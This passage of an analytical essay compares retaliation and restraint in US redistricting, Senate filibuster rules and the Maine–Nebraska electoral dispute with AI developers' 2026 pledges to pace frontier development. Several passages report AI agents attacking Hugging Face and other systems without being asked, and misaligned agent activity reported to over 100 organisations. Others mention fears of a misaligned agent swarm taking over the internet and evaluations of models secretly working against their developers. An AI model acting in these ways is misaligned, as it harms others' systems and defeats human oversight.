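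California's legislators then wrote the condition into the amendment. Under the version of 18 August, the new map would take effect "only if Texas, Florida, or another state" adopted a new map. The California Legislature's *Assembly Constitutional Amendment No. 8* (2025) preserves this wording as deleted text. The other state's map had to take effect between August 2025 and the end of 2030, and it didn't count if a federal court had required it. Ohio, which had to redraw that year anyway, counted only if its legislators used a procedure that needs no votes from the minority party.

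The governor's summary that day referred to "any other Republican-led state", but the clause covered every state, so a new map in Democratic-led Maryland would also have triggered it.

On 19 August, California Assembly Democrats (2025) promoted the trigger as a guarantee that California would act only if others did. Two days later, legislators replaced the trigger with the phrase "In response to the congressional redistricting in Texas in 2025", which gives a reason for the new map but sets no condition.

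### Whether Texas had met the condition

Newsom wrote that "the trigger has been triggered". His office told KTLA (2025) that the text was deleted because Texas had "moved forward", so a condition no longer applied, and because the shorter version would be easier to explain to voters.

On 21 August, only the lower house in Texas had passed the map, by 88 votes to 52, so it was not yet law. JURIST's *Texas Governor enacts law redrawing state congressional maps to increase Republican seats* (2025) reports that the Texas Senate passed it on 23 August, by 18 to 11, and that Abbott signed it on 29 August. California therefore dropped its condition eight days before Texas met it. The gap mattered little in itself because Abbott had already promised to sign.

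But if Texas was certain to meet the condition within days, California would have lost almost nothing by keeping the clause. In practice, deleting it mainly protected California's map in case the Texas map later failed in court. When a reporter asked Newsom in August whether California would go ahead even if a court struck down the Texas map, he answered, "We're moving forward," according to CBS News' *What happens to California's redistricting after Texas' congressional maps were struck down*.

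California's voters approved the redistricting amendment, Proposition 50, on 4 November 2025 with about 64 percent of the vote. Two weeks later, a federal court blocked the Texas map, ruling by two to one that Texas had probably drawn it on racial lines. For three days, until a Supreme Court justice put that ruling on hold, Texas couldn't use the map that California's new districts were meant to counter. In December the full Court let Texas use the map, but California would have kept its new districts either way.

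The old clause would probably have led to the same result, because it covered any state and North Carolina had adopted a new map in October. Once another state had triggered the clause, California would have used its new districts until 2031, even if that state had gone back to its old ones.

California's response was conditional when Newsom made the threat but became unconditional on 21 August, when Texas could no longer stop it by backing down. California still didn't escalate, targeting five seats because Texas had, and the commission will draw the districts again in 2031. A fixed end date partly substitutes for the other side's ability to end retaliation by backing down, as in Green and Porter's model of a cartel, where price wars last a set length of time.

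The threat probably would not have deterred Texas even if California had kept the clause. Republicans controlled more of the states that could easily redraw their maps, so they could expect a net gain in seats if both parties did so.

### How the fight spread

Missouri, North Carolina and Ohio drew maps that favoured Republicans in four more seats between them, while a Utah court ordered a map with one new Democratic-leaning seat. In April 2026, Virginia voters approved a map that Democrats hoped would give them up to four more seats. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called the party's approach "maximum warfare". If every map had worked as intended, Republicans would have gained nine seats and Democrats ten.

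The balance didn't last. Virginia's highest court threw out the state's new map because legislators had broken the state constitution when they put it on the ballot (PBS News). Florida redrew its districts, aiming to gain four Republican seats. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Louisiana v. Callais* weakened the Voting Rights Act, which had protected many districts with large minority populations. Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee then each drew a map to gain one more Republican seat. By June, Republicans hoped to gain up to 16 seats from new maps, and Democrats six.

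According to Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026), Democrats needed to beat Kamala Harris's 2024 margins by 3.1 points to win a House majority under the old maps, and by 4.9 points under the new ones.

Once the custom had gone, states no longer needed a provocation to redraw their maps, and the later Republican maps don't seem to have been responses to California. Florida's legislature had set up a redistricting committee before California acted, and the three southern states acted because a court ruling had given them an opportunity.

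Some legislators still refused to redraw their maps, including Republicans in Kansas, Democrats in Illinois and the Democratic president of Maryland's Senate. In Indiana, Republicans held seven of the nine congressional seats and Trump wanted the other two. On 11 December 2025, after months of pressure from the White House, the state Senate rejected a new map by 31 votes to 19. *Indiana Republicans block new congressional map in rare break with Trump* (Volmert and Lamy, 2025) reports that 21 Republicans, more than half of the party's senators, voted against it.

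Their party punished the Republican senators who had voted no. Trump's allies spent at least $8.3 million on the primaries the following May, and one senator, Travis Holdman, faced more than $1.3 million in attack advertising. Ballotpedia's *Record high number of Republican senators lose Indiana primaries* (2026) found that at least six of them lost. No more than one Republican incumbent in the Indiana Senate had lost a primary in any earlier year since 2010.

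### After the 2026 elections

Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 House seats in November 2026, up from 215 two years before. Many people concluded that the Republican maps had backfired. In Texas, Republicans gained one redrawn seat near Dallas but lost two they already held in the south of the state. Republicans had held 10 of North Carolina's 14 seats, but *Four States May Redraw Their Congressional Maps After Midterm Blue Tsunami* (Stanton, 2026) found Democrats leading in 10. A court had blocked Missouri's map for the election, and voters then rejected it.

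A new map can backfire because winning more seats with the same voters makes each seat less safe. Suppose 540 voters support one party across ten districts of 100 voters each. If the map puts 66 of them in each of six districts and 36 in each of the other four, the party wins six seats. If it puts 56 in each of nine districts and 36 in the last, the party wins nine. But if seven supporters in every district switch sides, the party still wins six seats under the first map and wins none under the second.

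Counting seats lost doesn't show that this happened, however, because Republicans would have lost seats in such a bad year under any maps. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, compared the results with how Republicans would have done under the old maps. He found that the new maps won them several extra seats, though the national Democratic victory was much bigger than this effect. The new maps helped Republicans in Texas and Florida, and may have backfired in North Carolina.

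The result gave Democrats a reason to stop retaliating, because many Republicans have lost interest in further redraws. Indiana's governor, Mike Braun, said "you'd have to be an idiot" to expect the idea to return in the next session. Groups tied to Braun had helped pay for the advertising against Holdman. According to Wolf's *How every state could draw a new House map for 2028* (2026), Republicans have also lost the power to pass new maps alone in seven states, including Texas.

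Democrats' responses so far vary by state. ABC News' *After mid-decade redistricting backfires for Republicans, Democrats split on redrawing congressional maps* (2026) reports that the governors of New Jersey and Pennsylvania aren't pursuing new maps, while Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, would sign a new map. Maryland voters have made a redraw legally easier, and New York may put the question to its voters in 2027. Jeffries wants Congress to ban both partisan gerrymandering and mid-decade redraws, but says Democrats won't "unilaterally disarm" if Republicans keep redrawing.

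Jeffries's position is still conditional. Wisconsin's may not be, because Republicans there hadn't redrawn the map mid-decade, and Democrats won half of the state's eight seats under the existing map. But Democrats have a separate complaint, that Trump carried six of that map's eight districts while winning the state by less than a point. Not all Republicans have stopped redistricting, either. Mississippi's governor said in May that he wanted a new map by 2027, though it's unclear whether his party still does.

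### The Senate's rules for nominations

The Senate dropped its restraints more slowly. A president needs the Senate's approval to appoint judges and senior officials, and until 2013 it took 60 of the 100 senators to end debate on a nominee. A minority of 41 could therefore block a nominee by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. But the majority could abolish this power at any time by voting to reinterpret the rules, which senators called the "nuclear option".

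Between 2003 and 2005, Democrats blocked ten of George W. Bush's nominees to the federal appeals courts, and Republicans threatened to end judicial filibusters by a simple majority vote, known as the "nuclear option". In May 2005, seven senators from each party made a deal. The seven Democrats would filibuster nominees only in "extraordinary circumstances", and in return the seven Republicans would oppose any change to the rules until the end of that Congress, in January 2007.

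The deal was enforceable because neither party had the votes to defect without some of the fourteen senators. Republicans had 55 seats and needed 50 votes, since the vice president could break a tie, but without their seven they had 48. Democrats and an allied independent had 45 seats and needed 41 votes to sustain a filibuster, but without their seven they had 38. If either group of seven broke the deal, the other could respond at the next vote.

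Each senator decided what counted as "extraordinary", which left as much room for argument as the vaguer thresholds in AI developers' frameworks do. The agreement also depended on the particular senators who made it, and only five of the fourteen were still in the Senate when the next crisis came in 2013.

| Date | Who changed the rules | What changed | What they blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Democrats, 52–48 | A simple majority can end debate on any nominee except one to the Supreme Court | Republican filibusters of Barack Obama's nominees, including three to an important appeals court |
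| April 2017 | Republicans, 52–48 | The same for the Supreme Court | The 2013 change, and the Democratic filibuster of Neil Gorsuch |
| April 2019 | Republicans, 51–48 | At most 2 hours of further debate, down from 30, for most lower-ranking nominees | Democrats' use of the full 30 hours to delay Donald Trump's nominees |
| September 2025 | Republicans, 53–45 | A single vote can confirm many lower-ranking officials at once | Democrats' refusal to let such nominees through without a recorded vote |

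In 2013, the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, warned Senate Democrats that they would regret ending the filibuster for most nominees, perhaps sooner than they thought. They ended it anyway, and in 2017 McConnell led Republicans in ending it for Supreme Court nominees too. By then Democrats had a newer grievance, because Republicans had refused for most of 2016 to consider Merrick Garland, Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court. Democrats filibustered Neil Gorsuch, Trump's nominee for the same seat, partly for that reason, and Republicans cited that filibuster when they changed the rule.

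Each party responded to the other's use of the existing rules by changing the rules, so each response went further than the action that provoked it. When Democrats controlled the Senate again, from 2021 to 2025, they didn't restore the 60-vote requirement and confirmed more than 230 judges under the lower threshold.

### Maine's warning to Nebraska

Maine and Nebraska are the only states that split their electoral votes by congressional district. The others give all of theirs to the statewide winner. In practice, Democrats can win one vote in Nebraska, from the district around Omaha, and Republicans can win one in rural Maine.

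In April 2024, Trump and Nebraska's governor, Jim Pillen, backed a bill to give all of Nebraska's electoral votes to the statewide winner, including the one awarded separately by the Omaha district. That vote could have decided the election. If Kamala Harris had won the safe Democratic states plus Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, she would have had a bare majority of 270 with Omaha's vote and a 269–269 tie without it. In a tie, the House would have chosen the president under a procedure that favoured Republicans.

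On 26 April, the Democratic majority leader in Maine's House, Maureen Terry, said that if Nebraska made the change, Maine's legislature would feel compelled to respond. The response would have restored Harris's total to 270 and left Nebraska's Republicans with no net gain. Neither state made the change.

Maine's threat was much better than California's. Each state had one vote to take from the other party, so Republicans couldn't expect to win the exchange by bringing in more states. Maine would also have had no reason to act if Nebraska held back.

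Even so, the threat probably explains only part of Nebraska's restraint. Supporters of the change lacked the 33 votes, out of 49 legislators, needed to overcome a filibuster. An attempt to attach the proposal to another bill had failed by 36 votes to 8 earlier in April, and the legislature had adjourned before Terry spoke. A similar bill had fallen one vote short in 2016, when Maine hadn't threatened anything.

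The best test came in September 2024, when Republicans made a last push for a special session in Nebraska. An ordinary Maine law takes effect 90 days after the legislature adjourns, and Maine's Democrats lacked the two-thirds majority needed to make one effective immediately, so it was already too late for Maine to retaliate before the November election or the electors' meeting on 17 December. Nebraska still didn't act, because Mike McDonnell, a state senator from Omaha who had recently left the Democratic Party, refused to support a change so close to an election. He was widely thought to be considering a run for mayor of Omaha, whose residents valued the city's electoral vote.

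Republicans may have deliberately delayed that push until Maine could no longer respond, which would be evidence that the threat worked for a while. They may also have just become more interested as the election approached. In April 2025, when Maine had plenty of time to respond before 2028, Nebraska's legislators tried again and got 31 votes, two short. Local opposition was therefore enough to stop the change in September 2024, and Maine's warning was at most an additional reason it failed to happen during the spring and summer.

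### Why retaliation outlasts its cause

Politicians may gain from retaliating even if it doesn't change what the rival does. The Texas Tribune (2025) noted that Newsom rose significantly in polls for the next Democratic presidential nomination in August and September 2025 and took the lead. Indiana's senators lost their seats for refusing to retaliate, months before anyone could know whether their restraint had hurt their party. Wolf thinks their restraint helped the party, because Republicans would have lost seats in November under the map the senators rejected.

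In the stag hunt described earlier, holding back was worth it if a player was at least two-thirds confident that its rival would do the same. If supporters add a reward of this kind, b, to the payoff from racing, the required confidence becomes (2+b)/3. A reward of 0.5 raises it from 67 to 83 percent, and with a reward above 1, no amount of confidence is enough. A penalty for holding back has the same effect.

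New rules also create people who depend on them. Between 2017 and 2022, the Senate confirmed four Supreme Court justices, three chosen by a Republican and one by a Democrat, with 50 to 54 votes each. Under the old rule, any of these nominations could have failed. Democrats elected from California's redrawn districts will similarly have a personal interest in keeping those districts until 2031, whatever Texas does.

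One party can drop a restraint alone, but restoring it usually takes both. If a Senate majority brings back the 60-vote rule, it limits itself at once, and the next majority can abolish the rule again with 51 votes. Kevin Kiley, a California Republican whose own district was at risk, introduced a bill in 2025 to ban mid-decade redistricting everywhere. Jefferson Public Radio's *Why ruling in Texas redistricting case won’t impact California* (2025) reported that House leaders hadn't moved to hold a vote on it. The ban Jeffries wants would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Two-thirds of the House is 290 votes if everyone votes, so Democrats would need up to 33 Republicans. If states made an agreement that took effect only when enough of them had joined, none would have to restrain itself before the others did.

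The parties also disagree about who started the redistricting fight. Newsom said Texas "shot the first bullet". Abbott said the Texas map better reflected how Texans vote, which would make it a correction rather than an attack. When the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) let Texas use its map, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the motive in both Texas and California was "partisan advantage pure and simple", a description that does not distinguish the first move from the reply.

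Two sides can both sincerely follow tit-for-tat and still never stop retaliating, because each believes its own last move evened the score. Republicans often trace the fight over judges to the filibusters of 2003 or the Senate's rejection of Robert Bork for the Supreme Court in 1987, while Democrats trace it to the many Clinton nominees who never got a hearing in the 1990s. Britain and Germany similarly disputed who had first bombed cities on purpose.

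### Where companies differ

Some of these mechanisms should be weaker among AI developers. A party's supporters often enjoy seeing the other side lose, but a company's customers have little reason to reward it for removing a safeguard because a rival did. Investors don't always punish restraint, since Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its delay in November 2026. A developer can also restore a safeguard without a constitutional amendment or a rival's vote, although it may lose business.

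When one party loses a seat, the other wins it, so the parties share little interest in restraint beyond avoiding the trouble of constantly redrawing districts. AI developers have a stronger reason to hold back together, because a catastrophe caused by one developer's model could harm all of them.

Other differences make restraint harder for companies. A party that loses an election usually returns to power within a few years, so the party in power has reason to worry about how its rival will use a new rule. A developer that expects to win permanently does not. In the Senate in 2005, fourteen senators could hold both parties to a deal because each party needed their votes, but no comparable group of employees or directors has that power over several AI companies.

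AI companies also gain something like these new beneficiaries when they relax a safety limit. If a developer relaxes its limits on cybersecurity work because a rival did, its customers may build products that rely on the relaxed version. When the rival restores its limits, those customers will object to the developer doing the same, and the sales team will probably side with them.

Each party at least knew what the other had done, because the Texas bill and the date Abbott signed it were public. Developers that can't see each other's safeguards may disagree about whether anyone has defected, as well as who defected first.

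## The 2026 pledges to slow AI development together

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the leaders of the four biggest American AI developers all endorsed slower AI development. Since early 2025, three of those companies had been making their safety promises depend more on what rivals did. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let in outside evaluators and Anthropic had delayed a model, but the four companies still had no joint limit on how fast they could develop AI.

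### The July statement and the September endorsements

The phrase they used came from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by their own staff. It was published in July with 1,171 signatures and later reached 1,386. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI research across the industry. They warned that capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone could understand or control, and wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

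The statement asked for the option to slow down, but the signatories didn't promise to do anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that everyone else knows it. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fear spreads because each developer is unsure how reluctant the other is to race, so a public list that includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI could reduce that fear a little. But the signatories gave up almost nothing by signing, and most of them don't decide when their companies train models.

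Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also signed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for going further: AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

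By "pacing" Amodei did not mean a halt. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The plan had three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
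2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step was a promise that Anthropic could keep alone. It is meant to make a later slowdown verifiable and doesn't slow development by itself. Fudenberg and Koh had suggested the same measure to help a developer that is holding back reassure its rivals.

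Three rival AI leaders endorsed Dario Amodei's essay within nine hours of its publication, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI was formerly called xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. In the statements Berkowitz quotes, none of the three named a speed, a date or a condition for starting.

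Hassabis and Amodei had already said in January that they wanted a slowdown that others joined, so Altman's and Musk's agreement was the bigger news. In a stag hunt, each developer should be more willing to hold back after hearing this from every important rival. But such statements are weak evidence that a developer will hold back, and the executives also had a political motive for making them. The midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a mandatory pause. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

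Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This signal probably required a greater sacrifice than a message of support, but a private company can still train models as fast as it likes.

### David Sacks's challenge

Late that night David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season trick. (Regulatory capture means companies getting rules written to suit themselves.) Sacks had spent the day promoting the argument that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, so he was daring the companies to do something he seemed to think unwise.

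If a company accepts the dare and slows down alone, that is good evidence that it meant what it said, because an insincere company would have little reason to do so. If it keeps going, that is much weaker evidence of insincerity, since a sincere developer in a stag hunt also keeps going when it doubts that others will follow. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company is sincere, that a sincere company would slow down alone one time in five, and that an insincere one never would. If the company doesn't slow down, the observer should still think there is a 44 percent chance that it is sincere.

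Anthropic partly took up the challenge eleven weeks later, when it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI had also lost time by then, but not entirely by choice. Forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release had set it back by weeks to months, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. A company that pauses because its agents have broken into other people's systems may be acting responsibly, but it hasn't shown that it would give up progress for a joint slowdown.

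### The White House Accord

The government first responded with another set of voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump hosted AI executives and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*.

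According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counts four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The promises cover how a company checks its work, and a company could keep all of them while developing models at full speed.

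Even so, the Accord may help a later slowdown. Its commitments don't depend on what rivals do, so a signatory can't cite a competitor's carelessness as a reason to skip an audit. The signatories also include Nvidia and Meta, which were not among the four developers whose leaders had spoken up on 12 September. But a company that breaks the voluntary accord faces little beyond embarrassment, at least until the White House gives it legal force.

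### OpenAI's outside assessors

Altman had responded to Anthropic's promise on 12 September by pledging that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge.

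OpenAI gives assessors access based on what each assessment needs, which can include source code, training data, unfinished models and conversations with researchers. An employee can usually look around more freely. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and will set its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish findings.

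The publication rules are a compromise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which would make it hard for OpenAI to withhold details without readers knowing. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

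OpenAI described the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz suspected that the company was retreating from that stronger promise, but hoped the agreements would lead to something better. OpenAI calls them a first phase, so it is too early to say that the company has broken the pledge. If it has weakened the pledge, competition is not an obvious reason, because Anthropic had promised more and its evaluators had already started work.

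More fundamentally, these assessments aren't designed to verify a joint slowdown. Amodei wanted evaluators inside companies mainly to verify pacing commitments, whereas Apollo, METR and Goodfire are looking for misaligned models and weak monitoring. They might learn in passing how fast OpenAI is developing AI, but OpenAI hasn't committed to a pace they could check this against.

### Amodei's second essay

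In November, Amodei (2026) turned from promises to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law with five parts. Developers would have to assess the risks of the models they release, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit meant to rule out full recursive self-improvement, and it would pace the most advanced development more generally. Anthropic had taken some voluntary steps towards these principles, which he hoped to formalise over time.

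Amodei also explained how a company might improve its rivals' conduct without threatening them, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few such messages, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The embedded evaluators partly fit this idea, since OpenAI promised within hours to match Anthropic and signed its agreements nine weeks later. But OpenAI matched at a lower standard and cited the Accord as its reason. Recruits may also care less about a slowdown than about evaluators, because many of them want to work on the most advanced models.

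Amodei wrote that he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In the same sentence he said he believed AI could be built safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this is a stronger promise than anything in the company's formal policy, because it doesn't depend on rivals. But it appears in brackets in a personal essay, and it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which nobody outside the company can test.

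By early December the main pledges stood as follows:

| Promise | Condition | Check | Conduct so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: give outside evaluators employee-like access | None | The evaluators themselves | Evaluators had begun work by November |
| OpenAI: do the same | None stated | The evaluators themselves | Agreements with four assessors, with access limited to what each task needs |
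| Six companies, in the Accord: internal controls, audits and board oversight | None, but the Accord is voluntary | Internal and external auditors | OpenAI presents its agreements with assessors as compliance |
| Leaders of four developers: support a slower pace | Coordination among companies and, for Amodei, a continuing lead over China | No agreed measure of pace | Anthropic delayed a model by at least six weeks; OpenAI paused after its agents misbehaved |
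| Anthropic: stop if it concludes that nobody can build AI safely | Its own belief | None | Amodei says he still believes it is possible |
| Amodei: support a full pause | A verifiable global freeze that includes China | None agreed | Condition not met |

The companies have made the most progress on the promises that don't depend on what rivals do. Those promises are also the easiest to keep, so the pattern doesn't prove that the conditions on rivals' behavior are delaying the others.

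### The condition about China

Amodei argued that democratic countries could slow down by themselves only by as much as American companies' lead over authoritarian regimes, "chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". If they slowed by more, he wrote in September, Chinese projects would pull ahead and threaten national security.

Suppose American developers are six months ahead and both countries progress at the same speed. If the Americans halve their speed, their lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. They make six months' worth of progress in that year, so they gain six months of extra time for safety work. If they stop completely, the lead lasts only six months, and they again gain six months. However they spread out the slowdown, the extra time can't exceed the lead.

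Amodei hoped a slowdown would provide an extra year or two, but Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American lead in research and development at a few months. Anthropic seems to have held a similar view in May, when its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* described Chinese developers as "not far behind" in model intelligence. If the relevant lead is a few months, a slowdown without China can't provide the time Amodei wants.

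Parrack thinks a different lead is more important. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and a leading American developer has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because each additional computer speeds up research less than the one before, Parrack estimates that this advantage makes the American developer about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. It could run at 53 percent of its full speed and still keep up with China indefinitely. A capability 12 months away at full speed would instead take almost 23 months, giving the developer nearly 11 extra months without using up any of its lead.

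So the same condition permits a slowdown of a few months or of a year or more, depending on which lead Amodei means. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes a similar complaint, asking which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much and for how long. Even the lead in computing power is hard to measure. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's May paper cited an analysis projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026, a ratio of 25 to 1 rather than 9 to 1. The two figures measure different things, and Chinese developers can also use smuggled American chips or rent data centres abroad.

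Uncertainty about the lead reduces how much of a slowdown developers can promise, even if the lead itself doesn't change. Suppose American developers think their lead over China is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months. Their expected lead is six months, but to be 90 percent sure of staying ahead, they can slow down by only 1.2 months. If better information narrowed the range to between 4 and 8 months, the expected lead would be the same, but they could slow down by 4.4 months, almost four times as much. The estimate will often come from the developers themselves, who have an interest in underestimating the lead.

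Parrack warns that the American lead is close to illusory if China can steal a model's weights, copy algorithmic secrets or distil American models (train its own models on their output). On that view, a cautious developer should assume it has almost no lead and never slow down. But if Chinese developers stay close mainly by copying, they will have less to copy when the Americans slow down, so both may slow down together. Parrack also points out that a slower pace would give American companies time to improve their security, which protects the lead.

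The condition also gives China little reason to cooperate. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining export controls on chips, and the slowdown he describes would keep American companies ahead throughout. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China dismissed the September plan as a "Cold War tactic". Japan rejected the 1936 naval treaty for a similar reason. There has been some cooperation since September, and Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is useful after an accident, but it doesn't show either country how fast the other is developing AI.

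By November, Amodei seemed less worried about the size of the lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises him as answering that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But on 7 December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone.

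These positions are consistent if slowing down is different from stopping. American companies may slow down without China as long as they stay ahead, but they may stop only if China does too. The condition for stopping is much harder to meet, because China has to agree and each country has to be able to check that the other has stopped. An ambiguous report from a Chinese data centre would be enough for that condition to fail.

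The argument about China also applies only to a slowdown that all the leading American developers join. If Anthropic stops and OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't, the American lead over China stays roughly where it was. Anthropic could therefore delay its model in November without contradicting anything Amodei wrote about China. A company that stops alone risks falling behind other American companies, and that risk was the subject of a separate dispute that autumn.

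### Whether one company should stop first

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had long distinguished a mutual pause from a unilateral one. In his earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a mutual pause keeps having to explain that the proposal isn't for the United States to stop while China races ahead. The supporter accepts that China might refuse, or might agree and then secretly defect, and would rather debate those objections.

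In a post in autumn 2026, Alexander argued against a position he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, under which companies that take the dangers of AI seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, their employees should quit regardless of their role, and countries should restrict AI even if others won't. Alexander objected that SURA's supporters had no plan for what happens if the race goes on.

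Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments. He doesn't expect it to happen, so he also wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, sets it out in steps:

1. The companies that care most about safety race ahead and build as large a lead as they can over those that don't.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
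3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the others catch up.

Alexander opposes SURA mainly because the careful companies would have no lead left to use in the third step if they stopped now. His argument resembles Anthropic's argument that careless developers would set the pace if careful ones stopped.

Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that the plan is in practice no different from that of people who openly want their side to dominate, because both groups think they are the good ones and should therefore build powerful AI first. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and Plan C fails this test because every company can consider itself the careful one. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a response in which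 Alexander wrote that he favoured bargains that benefit everyone, and that a pause among the most safety-minded companies was only his second choice. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree on a pause.

That risk looks serious. Plan C delays restraint until a short head start is worth the most, which is when restraint breaks down in the repeated game. The companies would also have spent the preceding months racing one another. And the "last possible moment" depends on the same uncertain estimate of the lead as Amodei's limit. If the companies think they have a six-month lead but actually have two months, a less careful company releases its model first, and Plan C will only have sped up the race.

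The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposed that one leading company announce that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps smaller capabilities research too. The company would move the affected staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if the other companies didn't follow.

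This is roughly how tit-for-tat begins, and the cost is limited. In the stag hunt from earlier, suppose the race will last 24 months. Racing together is worth 2 a month to each developer, holding back together is worth 4 and holding back alone is worth 0. A company that keeps racing gets 48. If it stops alone for three months, it gets nothing in that time, and then for 21 months it gets 4 a month if its rival has joined it and 2 if not. With a probability p that the rival joins, stopping first is at least as good when

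21 × (4p + 2(1−p)) ≥ 48,

so p has to be at least one in seven, or 14 percent. A six-month trial needs a 33 percent chance of success, and a twelve-month trial is worthwhile only if the rival is certain to join. A short trial is therefore much easier to justify, provided it gives rivals enough time to respond. The company may also fall behind for good. If racing again after a failed three-month trial is worth only 1.5 a month instead of 2, the required chance rises from 14 to 31 percent.

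Alexander had assumed that companies would more readily promise to pause if others do than pause on their own. Irving disagreed, because a company that makes a conditional promise has to act later on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and he doesn't think companies tend to do that. A company that pauses first can also define the pause to fit its own teams and projects, without negotiating a definition that suits everyone.

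The months after September give some support to Irving. If every company promises to slow down only when the others do, they can all keep their promises either by slowing down together or by continuing to race. Four leaders endorsed pacing on the same day, but none had to act until another did. It would also have been hard to tell whether anyone had acted. OpenAI paused training that autumn, but in response to its agents' behaviour, and a rival that had promised to match a pause could have argued either way about whether this one counted.

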